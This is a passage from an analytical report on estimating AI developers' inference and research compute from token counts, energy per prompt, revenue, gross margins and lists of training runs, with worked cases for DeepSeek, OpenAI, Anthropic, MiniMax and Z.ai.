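If the outsider instead knew only that Google's models generated 133 million tokens per second, their estimate would range from 24,000 to 960,000 chips, depending on the prompt length they assumed.

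Model size affects the estimate about as much as prompt length does. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters to Kimi K2.6's 32 billion, which would raise the estimate from 24,000 chips to about 37,000. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, and Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's largest models in the same range. If Kimi K3's active parameters grew in proportion to its total, the estimate would be about 67,000 chips. A model of that size with 128,000-token prompts would need roughly 190,000 chips, which is still only 14% of Google's running fleet. The true figure could also be below 24,000, because many of Google's tokens come from short summaries in search results, which probably don't need a trillion-parameter model.

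Newer counts raise the estimate a little. In May, Google's programming interfaces, through which other companies' software uses its models, handled about 19 billion tokens a minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they handled nearly 32 billion by October, up 40% over the previous three months. This count leaves out Google's own products. If only the interfaces grew after May, and the monthly total includes them, Google was processing about 1.4 billion tokens per second in October. If everything grew at the same pace, it was processing about 2 billion. Assuming the standard request, these rates imply between 28,000 and 40,000 chips.

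With growth this fast, the date of a token count matters too. Google's monthly total was about 480 trillion in May 2025, roughly a seventh of the figure a year later. If growth was steady, the average over those twelve months was about 1.4 quadrillion a month. A budget for that period based on the latest count would overstate Google's inference more than twofold.

The same calculation for the whole world gives an equally small answer. Epoch AI cites the newsletter Exponential View's estimate that all providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second. This would need around 100,000 GB200 chips, or 250,000 H100e, which is about 2% of the computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference that year, so 2% looks far too low. Either the token counts leave out a lot of work, or real services get much less out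 of their chips than the formulas imply.

### DeepSeek's day

Testing the method directly requires a company that has disclosed both its token and chip counts. DeepSeek did so in March 2025 for one 24-hour period at the end of February. 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology news site, focused on the theoretical profit margin the disclosure implied, but the technical figures, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, are more useful here. They cover DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size.

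DeepSeek's models took in 608 billion input tokens that day, 342 billion of them cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens. The service used an average of 226.75 nodes (servers with eight H800 chips each), or 1,814 chips, and a peak of 278 nodes, or 2,224 chips.

DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with each other. It also reported that a node processed about 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill, including cached tokens, or generated about 14,800 output tokens per second during decode. At those speeds, the day's input would keep 95 nodes busy and the output 131. The total of 226 or 227 nodes matches the average DeepSeek reported. This rules out a careless error in the published totals, although DeepSeek could have calculated the speeds from those totals.

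An outsider with only the token counts could have estimated DeepSeek's inference compute fairly closely. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an independent test from May 2025, in which engineers ran DeepSeek's model on 12 nodes of eight H100s. Like DeepSeek, they used separate nodes for prefill and decode. They reached 52,300 input tokens per second per prefill node and 22,300 output tokens per second per decode node.

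At those speeds, the 266 billion fresh input tokens need 59 nodes for the day and the 168 billion output tokens need 87. The total is 146 nodes, or about 1,170 chips, and DeepSeek used 55% more. Most of the difference is probably because chips always have a full queue of requests in a benchmark but not in a live service. If the outsider had ignored the cache and treated all 608 billion input tokens as fresh, the estimate would have been 222 nodes, which is almost exactly right, but only because overcounting the fresh tokens would have offset the original underestimate.

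Epoch AI's speed for a GB200 rack, about 50,000 tokens of all kinds per second per chip, gives a much worse estimate for the same day. Adjusted for DeepSeek's slightly larger number of active parameters, and with cached tokens left out, that speed implies the day's work would need about 116 GB200s, or 290 H100e. DeepSeek used more than six times that. Several differences make this estimate lower. The GB200 calculation assumes 2026 software, a full load and fast 4-bit arithmetic, whereas DeepSeek used 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Output also takes more time per token, and it made up 39% of the tokens that DeepSeek's chips had to process, against 11% in the standard request.

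A sixfold error would outweigh everything else in a fleet budget. The LMSYS test did better because it used the same model and nearly the same chips within three months of the day DeepSeek reported on. Outsiders usually can't match the model, since most large companies don't publish theirs. But they can at least use speeds from the right period and the right generation of chips, then allow for a live service needing perhaps one and a half times as many chips as a benchmark implies.

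Another way to check an estimate is to convert it into utilisation. Processing DeepSeek's 434 billion fresh and output tokens took about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, counting two operations per active parameter per token. That is about 20% of what 1,814 H800s could do in a day at their 16-bit peak. Training DeepSeek-V3 used 34% of peak, counted the same way. An estimate that implies inference at well over 34% is suspect, at least for chips and software of that period.

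DeepSeek's day also shows why an inference estimate should use average rather than peak chip use. The peak was 23% above the average, and at night DeepSeek moved some of its inference nodes to research and training. Its inference therefore took about 43,500 chip-hours (1,814 chips multiplied by 24 hours). An outsider who assumed that all 2,224 peak chips ran inference around the clock would get 53,400 chip-hours, and would then count the night-time research twice, once as inference and again as research. A company that can't reassign its chips so easily would have more idle time.

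Inference on this scale takes up a large share of a small fleet. At 43,500 chip-hours a day, DeepSeek's service would use as many chip-hours in 64 days as the official training of DeepSeek-V3 did.

### Energy per prompt

If a company discloses how many prompts it receives but not how many tokens, an outsider can multiply the number of prompts per day by the energy each one uses, then convert the resulting power into chips. For example, in mid-2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average query used about 0.34 watt-hours.

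Together these come to 850 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 35 MW, which could run about 24,000 H100s. OpenAI's year-end power figures imply that it had about 1.1 GW in the middle of 2025. If half of that went to inference, its inference fleet had around 530 MW, 15 times the estimate from usage.

Altman's figure could be wrong, since he didn't explain what OpenAI had measured. But the average prompt would have to use about 5 watt-hours to fill the gap. In Epoch AI's model, a GB200 rack draws about 150 kilowatts. At the speeds above, a request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer uses about 0.1 watt-hours, one with a 25,000-token prompt about 0.35, and one with a 128,000-token prompt about 4.2. To use 5 watt-hours, the average ChatGPT prompt would need to be about as long as a novel, or the chips would have to be many times less efficient than the model assumes. DeepSeek's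 figures for one day suggest that chips do lose some efficiency in practice, but a sixfold loss would explain only part of a 15-fold gap.

Most of the rest must come from work that a count of ordinary prompts leaves out, such as the long chains of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. At the decode speed of DeepSeek's nodes, and assuming 1,450 watts per chip, a 500-token answer uses about 0.1 watt-hours, and one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses more than 2. If 0.34 watt-hours is the figure for a typical short exchange, a modest share of these longer answers would raise the average well above that.

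Agents cause a similar problem, because one user instruction can trigger tens or hundreds of requests to the model. Generating images and video also takes computing that text token counts do not measure. The ChatGPT count also excludes requests that reach OpenAI's models through other companies' software.

Spare capacity also contributes. If ChatGPT's busiest hour were 23% above its average, as DeepSeek's was, daily variation in usage would explain very little. OpenAI may hold much more in reserve for outages and growth, and some of the power it counted may have been for chips not yet in service, but there is little public evidence on either.

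Prompt counts have become a poorer guide since then. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) gives ChatGPT's user count for September 2026, 1.2 billion, but not its prompt count or energy use. Quilici and colleagues report that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April. OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip, which its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* describes as producing more tokens per kilowatt than rival chips. The energy per prompt will fall as OpenAI brings such chips into use.

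A budget that listed 35 MW for OpenAI's inference in mid-2025 would leave about 500 MW of chips unaccounted for. An outsider would read that as a surplus of several hundred thousand H100e, although most of those chips were probably serving customers.

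## Estimating inference from prices and accounts

A company pays for every chip-hour it uses, whether the chips are writing short answers, reasoning at length or generating video. An outsider can therefore start from the company's revenue and work back to its chips, without knowing how many tokens or prompts it handled:

inference cost = revenue × (1 − gross margin) + cost of serving free users

chip-hours = inference cost ÷ price of a chip-hour

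Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what a company sells. For an AI developer, those costs are mostly inference. If a developer has $100 million in revenue in a quarter at a 60% gross margin and has no free users, it spends about $40 million on inference. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 20 million chip-hours, or about 9,300 chips running all quarter.

Revenue is often easier to find than token counts, especially once a company goes public and has to publish audited accounts. Margins are harder to find and can change a great deal within a year.

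### DeepSeek's day in dollars

DeepSeek's disclosure for one day in early 2025 gave a theoretical revenue as well as a chip count, so it can test this method too. The company priced every token as if it had come from R1, its reasoning model:

| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Fresh input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
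| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek compared this with a cost of about $87,000 for 1,814 chips over 24 hours, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The gross margin would have been 85%.

An outsider who knew only the revenue and treated it as the cost would have divided $562,000 by a chip's daily cost of $48 and estimated 11,700 chips, about 6.5 times the number DeepSeek used.

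The estimate also depends on the price list. V3 and R1 are the same size and take the same chip time per token, but DeepSeek charged roughly half as much for V3 because customers would pay more for R1. At V3's prices, the same tokens would have brought in about $281,000, which implies 5,800 chips.

If a company sells every token for more than it costs to produce, its revenue is a ceiling on what it spent on inference. The ceiling fails if the company gives tokens away or sells them at a loss. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower than the theoretical $562,000, because V3 was cheaper, its app was free and it offered discounts at night. If those reductions had removed more than 85% of the theoretical revenue, the real revenue would have fallen below the cost, and a ceiling on chips calculated from it would have been lower than the true number.

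### What a revenue figure hides

Outsiders who have no revenue figure sometimes estimate one from token counts and list prices. List prices can be far above what customers pay, mainly because companies charge less for cached input. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The typical agent request that Quilici and colleagues measured had an 88,000-token prompt, about 92% of it cached, and a 413-token answer. That request would bring in 18 cents at full list price, but 3.4 cents if cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones. Anthropic also gives discounts for work that can wait and to customers who commit to a minimum spend.

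Revenue in a company's accounts already reflects these discounts, but the revenue in news reports is often "annualised", meaning the latest month multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the annualised figure is much higher than what it earned over the year. Sacra puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 at $9 billion, but its actual revenue for the year was $4.585 billion. An outsider who used the annualised figure would have roughly doubled the inference estimate.

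Subscriptions weaken the link between revenue and chip use. They brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month. At list price, $200 buys 10 million output tokens from Opus 5.5, a larger Anthropic model. A subscriber whose agents write 50 million tokens in a month gets at least 80% off and may cost more than $200 to serve, while one who doesn't use the service costs almost nothing.

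Sales through cloud companies make inference costs harder to estimate, because developers may record the revenue differently. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay for its models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as its own revenue, and books the cloud companies' cut as a sales and marketing cost. Another developer might count only what it keeps. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and inference costs $30. The first developer reports a 70% margin on revenue of $100, and the second reports a 62.5% margin on revenue of $80. Both used the same chips, but an outsider who applied the second developer's margin to the first developer's revenue would overestimate its inference cost by 25%.

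Free users bring in no revenue, and whether the formula has to add their inference separately depends on the company's bookkeeping. If the company includes that inference in its direct costs, the margin already accounts for it, and adding it again would count it twice. If the company treats free use as a marketing expense, the margin excludes it, so it has to be added.

### The price of a chip-hour

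Turning dollars into chip-hours requires a price per chip-hour, which varies between developers. DeepSeek assumed $2. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 works out to about $2.07 per H100e-hour. Long contracts are usually cheaper than short ones, and a developer that runs out of capacity may have to pay the current market price.

Estimates of chip-hours from spending depend on the assumed hourly price. According to Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.863 billion, of which about $5 billion was higher-cost short-term compute. If every chip cost $2 an hour, that would have bought 4.9 billion chip-hours. If the short-term chips cost $4 an hour and the rest cost $2, it would have bought 3.7 billion, a quarter less.

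Prices per H100e-hour also vary by chip. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists four kinds in Anthropic's fleet: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives a rough average price. If the fleet did not shrink in the first half of 2026, it supplied at least 5.2 billion H100e-hours. Anthropic's expense for that half-year was $8.945 billion, so it paid at most $1.73 per H100e-hour. An outsider who assumed $2 would undercount its H100e-hours by at least 13%.

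Developers that own their chips do not pay a rental price. Google's cost for a TPU is the purchase price spread over several years, plus electricity and upkeep, with no cloud company's profit on top. Dividing that cost by a market rental price would give too few chip-hours. The same problem will increasingly affect estimates for Anthropic, which is leasing chips and data centres for itself under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

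### Anthropic's accounts

Epoch AI applied the revenue method to Anthropic for 2025, using figures that The Information, a technology news site, reported in December. Revenue of $4.5 billion at a 40% gross margin implies that inference cost $2.7 billion. In the same report, The Information put training at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI takes to mean all research computing. Inference was therefore about 40% of the two combined. At $2 per H100e-hour, $2.7 billion would have paid for an average of 154,000 H100e running all year.

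Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published in October 2026, provides much better evidence. A US company files a Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the main figures. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, and its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion.

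The expense line covers both research and serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, separately reports the cost of revenue for tokens served to customers, which was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. If all of that was spent on computing, inference for customers made up about 27% of the compute bill, and the other $6.5 billion went to research, staff use of Claude and perhaps free users. The true share could differ somewhat, because cost of revenue often includes payment fees and customer support.

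Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That is more than the company's total compute and infrastructure expense, so it probably includes other costs, such as researchers' pay. Adding it to the $2.4 billion would give a compute bill of $12.1 billion, about 35% too high.

These figures support Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. A 135% rise to $2.4 billion means serving customers cost about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. If the second-half cost was between those two numbers, the total for the year was between $2.0 billion and $3.4 billion, and Epoch AI's $2.7 billion is in the middle. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for inference and training also fits. Subtracting Anthropic's compute expense of $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025 leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is between the $2.0 billion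 of the quarter before and the $3.3 billion of the quarter after.

For 2026, however, the 40% margin would have been badly wrong. A cost of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion is a margin of about 85%, the figure used by Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The table shows four ways an outsider might have estimated Anthropic's inference in the first half of 2026:

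| Assumption | Inference cost | Average H100e at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue went on inference | $16.3 billion | 1,870,000 |
| 2025's margin of 40% still held | $9.8 billion | 1,120,000 |
| All compute expense was inference | $8.9 billion | 1,030,000 |
| Inference was the reported cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | 276,000 |

An outsider who kept using the old margin would have overestimated inference fourfold. The estimate would also have exceeded Anthropic's total spending on computing, which is impossible.

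### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but its audited accounts for 2025 have leaked. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main lines and reported that the Financial Times had verified the documents. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, summarises the newspaper's own report, which put total spending at $34 billion, research and development at about $19 billion and revenue at $13 billion. Zitron's more detailed figures, in billions of dollars, are:

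| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |

Cost of revenue is the item in the accounts closest to inference spending. OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue is 46% of the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, which agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate that inference took about half of the company's computing.

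The agreement is weaker than it looks, because some of the $7.5 billion probably did not pay for chips. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its reported cloud bill from all suppliers. That included $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and $10.59 billion under research and development, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training. OpenAI has also reportedly agreed to give Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, up to $2.6 billion for 2025. If cost of revenue includes that payment, it would explain why the total exceeds the cloud bill, and would leave as little as $4.9 billion for inference.

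Cost of revenue may leave out some inference spending. OpenAI paid Microsoft $527 million under sales and marketing, and some or all of that could have been for inference for free users. Adding all of it to the full $7.5 billion gives about $8.0 billion. Inference would then have taken between 30% and 49% of the cloud bill, which puts Epoch AI's estimate of half at the top of the range.

At $2.07 an hour, these costs would have kept between 270,000 and 440,000 H100e busy on average over the year. The calculation from ChatGPT's prompts and their energy use gave 24,000 for the middle of 2025. The accounts therefore suggest that the prompt count missed more than nine-tenths of OpenAI's inference. But they cannot be used to check the size of the whole fleet independently, because the $2.07 comes from dividing OpenAI's cloud bill by an estimate of that fleet.

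### Why an old margin goes wrong

Anthropic's gross margin rose from about 12% in the first half of 2025 to 85% a year later. Its total compute bill fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing (Parekh, 2026). Applying the earlier margin to Anthropic's later revenue would therefore greatly overstate its inference cost. The error would have been smaller for OpenAI, whose 2024 margin applied to its 2025 revenue gives an inference cost of about $9.4 billion instead of $7.5 billion.

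Margins also vary between companies. Epoch AI has figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Inference cost MiniMax 72% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai 33% in the first half. It cost Anthropic 15% of its revenue in 2026. Using the wrong company's figure could change an estimate almost fivefold.

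The revenue method is less precise for companies with higher margins, because it estimates inference spending from the part of revenue that is not margin. If the true margin is 40%, a guess of 45% puts inference at 55% of revenue instead of 60%, which is 8% too low. If the true margin is 85%, a guess of 90% puts it at 10% of revenue instead of 15%, which is a third too low.

A price cut can raise chip use without raising revenue. Suppose a company earns $100 million at an 80% margin, so inference costs $20 million. If it halves its prices and its customers buy twice as many tokens, revenue is still $100 million, but inference costs $40 million and the margin falls to 60%. An outsider who still assumed an 80% margin would miss half the chips used for inference. Real price cuts have often had smaller effects. Anthropic estimated that its price reductions lowered revenue by about $600 million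 between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so an outsider who tracked usage by revenue would have been off by only a few percent.

More efficient chips and software have the opposite effect. If a company serves the same tokens with half the chips and keeps its prices unchanged, its revenue stays the same and its chip use halves. This may be one reason Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year while the cost of serving its customers only a little more than doubled.

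Competition can make prices a better guide to cost. Anyone can download an open model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and sell access to it, and a seller who charges far more than the chips cost will lose customers to one who doesn't. The lowest price that several sellers keep up for months is probably not far above the cost of running the model efficiently. Only Anthropic and its partners can sell Claude, so its price is a much weaker guide to its cost. An outsider could instead estimate Claude's cost from the price of an open model of similar size, but would have to guess Claude's size.

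### When to average and when to use bounds

Averaging an estimate from usage with one from revenue works badly if the two are wrong in known and opposite directions. Benchmark speeds make usage estimates too low, and ignoring the profit margin makes revenue estimates too high. For DeepSeek's day, the usage estimate from benchmark speeds was 1,170 chips and the revenue estimate was 11,700. Their average is about 6,400, which is 3.5 times the true number. Even the geometric mean, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, is 3,700, twice the true number.

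Such estimates are more useful as bounds. A verifier who suspects undeclared chips should use the lower bound, because a shortage of declared computing capacity is hard to explain away if it appears even with the smallest plausible amount of inference. A verifier who suspects undeclared work on declared chips should use the upper bound and look for capacity left over even if inference was as large as revenue allows. Total compute spending, when a company publishes it, gives another upper bound. For Anthropic in early 2026, it was a little over half of revenue.

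Averaging two estimates makes sense when they cover the same customers and period, neither has an obvious bias, and their errors have different causes. Suppose the estimate from usage is 300,000 H100e, the estimate from a company's accounts is 450,000, and each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Their geometric mean is 367,000. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.33 (1.5^(1/√2)).

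The two estimates for OpenAI in 2025 differ by a factor of at least 11, so their average would not mean much. The estimate from the accounts deserves much more weight, because OpenAI had to pay for its chips whether or not the prompt count included all the work they did.

A company that knows verifiers will use its accounts could also manipulate them. To hide chips, it could book part of its inference as research, which would raise its reported margin and shrink the work that outsiders count as inference. To disguise secret research, it could book the cost of that research as inference. Auditors check that total spending is right, but the company decides how to divide the cost of a chip that serves customers by day and runs experiments at night. The total also leaves out any chips that a government or another company paid for.

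## Estimating research computing and adding up the training runs

Inference leaves traces in token counts, prices and revenue, but research leaves very few. When a developer spends a month on an idea that fails, it has nothing to release or sell, and outsiders usually never hear of the work. Yet research can be the largest item in the compute budget. In 2024 it took about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending, roughly twice as much as inference and final training runs combined.

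Outsiders start from the models a developer has released. They estimate how many chip-hours the final training runs took, then multiply by a ratio taken from the few companies whose research spending has become public.

### What research computing consists of

Experiments are probably the largest part of research computing. Researchers try an idea on a small model first, where a failed test uses few chip-hours, and then repeat the test at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The biggest tests, called derisking runs, are rehearsals for the final run. A hundred experiments that each use 1% of the final run's chip-hours, ten that each use 10%, and one full-size run that crashes halfway would together use 2.5 times as many chip-hours as the final run.

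Some full-size runs succeed but produce models that outsiders can't see. A company may decide not to release a model because a better one is nearly ready, or it may train a large model only to generate training data for the smaller ones it sells.

The rest is inference that no customer pays for. Models write synthetic data, which is text used to train other models. Researchers test each new model on thousands of questions and, increasingly, on long agent tasks. Staff also use finished models in their own work, which took little compute until recently.

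### Epoch AI's ratios

Denain and Wu (2026) provide the best public evidence on the size of research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, they compared the cost of final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai with the companies' total spending on what they call R&D compute, which covers research computing and final runs.

The estimate for OpenAI uses Epoch AI's earlier breakdown of the company's 2024 spending, which drew on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that only part of the cost appeared in that year's figures. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years and so counted $2 billion. That makes $5 billion of R&D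 compute, or $6.8 billion including inference.

The label "training" is misleading here. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million, so reading the $3 billion as the cost of final runs would overstate it about sixfold.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending in the documents for their Hong Kong stock market listings. Neither company's documents covered all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest twelve months available for each. Because developers pay for a model's computing some months before they release it, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with releases from a period one quarter later. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases in calendar 2025.

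They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This formula adds a price to the one used in the single-run test. The peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the H800's 16-bit figure, except for MiniMax-M2, which its developer trained with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is 15% to 35% for ordinary training, and the price is $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

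Across these ranges, the formula puts the cost of DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run anywhere from $4.0 million (35% utilisation at $1.50 per chip-hour) to $18.5 million (15% at $3.00). The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported would cost $5.6 million at $2 each, near the bottom of the range, because DeepSeek kept its chips unusually busy.

Denain and Wu handled this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random inputs and records how the answers spread. In each of 50,000 draws, they applied the same utilisation and price to all the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the chips and the market of the time. If they had drawn separate values for each model, the high and low errors would have partly cancelled and the result would have looked more certain than it is.

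| | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Research per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The last column is the multiplier an outsider needs to estimate research computing from the final run. It is 1 ÷ share − 1, with the 1 subtracted because R&D compute includes the final runs. Multiplying the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final run by it gives between 9.5 million and 26 million chip-hours of research computing. At MiniMax's ratio, the cluster of 2,048 chips could have done all the research and the final run in about eight months. It would have needed 19 months at OpenAI's ratio, and an outsider who expected everything to fit into a year would have reported a deficit.

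### How far to trust the ratios

All three companies probably spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final training runs, but the exact shares are much less certain.

OpenAI's figure depends on the guess that it spread its research costs over two years. If it spread them over three, those costs came to $3 billion in 2024, and the share of final runs falls to about 8%. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, the share rises to 12%. The documents also date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

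MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, and MiniMax disclosed too little about it for a precise estimate. Denain and Wu give its final run a median cost of $18 million, about 40% of MiniMax's total for 2025, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They think this is reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without Hailuo's final runs, the share drops to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. The interval corresponds to multipliers from 3.3 to 14.6.

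MiniMax's spending figure is also doubtful. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that the company spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, which is more than Denain and Wu give for a twelve-month period that includes those nine. If the nine-month figure is right and spending in the missing quarter matched the average of the other three, the total was about $189 million and final runs took about 17% of it.

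Z.ai's true share is probably below 12.3%, because its listing documents report what it paid other companies for computing but not what it spent on the chips it owns and leases.

Both Chinese shares may be too high because of the assumed utilisation. The middle of the assumed 15% to 35% range is about 23%, but DeepSeek reached 34% on the same type of chip. If MiniMax and Z.ai did equally well, their final runs took about a third less chip time than estimated, and their shares fall to roughly 15% and 8%.

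Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers lose time to debugging, failed jobs and gaps between runs. If final runs take 10% of spending and experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, final runs account for 18% of the FLOP. This matters less for a fleet budget, which counts chip-hours. But the spending ratio would understate research's share of chip-hours if the company ran its experiments on older chips, which cost less per hour.

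The ratio also changes from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for the final run of GPT-5, its main model of 2025, than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total. An outsider who multiplied the smaller final run by the 2024 ratio would have concluded, probably wrongly, that OpenAI was doing less research.

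### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company behind the leaders should need less compute for research. It can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours about what worked, study how their models behave, or train its own model on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible reduces the searching it has to do. If so, final runs should take up a larger share of R&D compute at lagging companies, and a verifier should use a smaller multiplier for them.

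MiniMax seems to fit, with more than twice OpenAI's share. Distillation may have let it use less compute for experiments. Anthropic has said that MiniMax ran a distillation campaign against its model Claude, collecting more than 13 million exchanges.

Z.ai does not clearly fit, because it was also far behind OpenAI in spending, yet its share was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's 9.6%. It may have distilled other companies' models too. The testing firm Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, though the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu consider the question open because they have only three companies to compare.

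The headline figure overstates the case for MiniMax, because the gap nearly disappears without Hailuo. As with inference, a verifier should use the low end of the evidence (a multiplier of about 3 for a follower) when looking for hidden chips, and the high end (10 or more) when looking for secret work on declared chips. A multiplier that high can account for almost any surplus.

### A check against inference

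An older argument, from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, provides a rough check on an estimate. Developers can get the same quality from a model by using more compute to train it or more to run it. As a rule of thumb, using ten times more compute for one reduces the compute needed for the other about tenfold. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could therefore move to 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 to 20. Total compute is lowest when the two are about equal.

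The rule still roughly holds when the trade-off is somewhat uneven. If ten times as much training compute cut inference compute a hundredfold, the split that used the least total compute would be two-thirds training and one-third inference, so the two would still be of similar size. The rule would fail if developers had already used up the ways of trading one for the other, or had badly misjudged demand.

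The cost of final training runs relative to inference was fairly similar at the three companies. Final runs cost about a quarter as much as inference at OpenAI in 2024, about 60% as much at MiniMax and about one and a half times as much at Z.ai, after scaling MiniMax's and Z.ai's inference spending to a full year. Total R&D compute varied far more relative to inference. It was 1.5 times inference at Anthropic in 2025, 2.8 times at OpenAI in 2024, 3.7 times at MiniMax and 20 times at Z.ai, which had few paying customers. An outsider can use inference to spot a wildly wrong figure for final runs, but not to estimate research computing.

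### Listing the runs

Using the multiplier requires a total for all final runs, and a developer may release a dozen models in a year. The outsider lists the models, converts each run to chip-hours and adds up the results. Epoch AI's evidence on OpenAI's models of 2024 and early 2025 gives a typical list. The conversions below assume 40% utilisation, except for the o-series reasoning models, where 10% is more realistic. The middle column is the geometric mean of the low and high estimates.

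| Model | Evidence | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | 86 | 185 | 396 |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 | 16 | 35 |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP | 0.7 | 7 | 70 |
| o-series | 1–30% of the compute of its base models | 0.7 | 4 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴–10²⁵ FLOP | 0.7 | 2 | 7 |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | 0.2 | 1.6 | 16 |

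(Chip-hours in millions.)

The middle estimates add up to about 215 million chip-hours. At $2.12 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, they would have cost $457 million, close to the $480 million that the 9.6% share implies. GPT-4.5 alone makes up 86% of the total. An outsider with limited time should therefore focus on estimating the size of GPT-4.5's training cluster and the length of the run, because even a large error in the GPT-4o mini estimate would barely change the total.

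Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from the hardware because it knew more about the cluster than about the model's FLOP. It had studied the cluster, a Microsoft site in Arizona, in satellite images. An estimate derived from hardware is fine for the multiplier, but using it to test the declared stock would be circular.

### Counting a shared base model once

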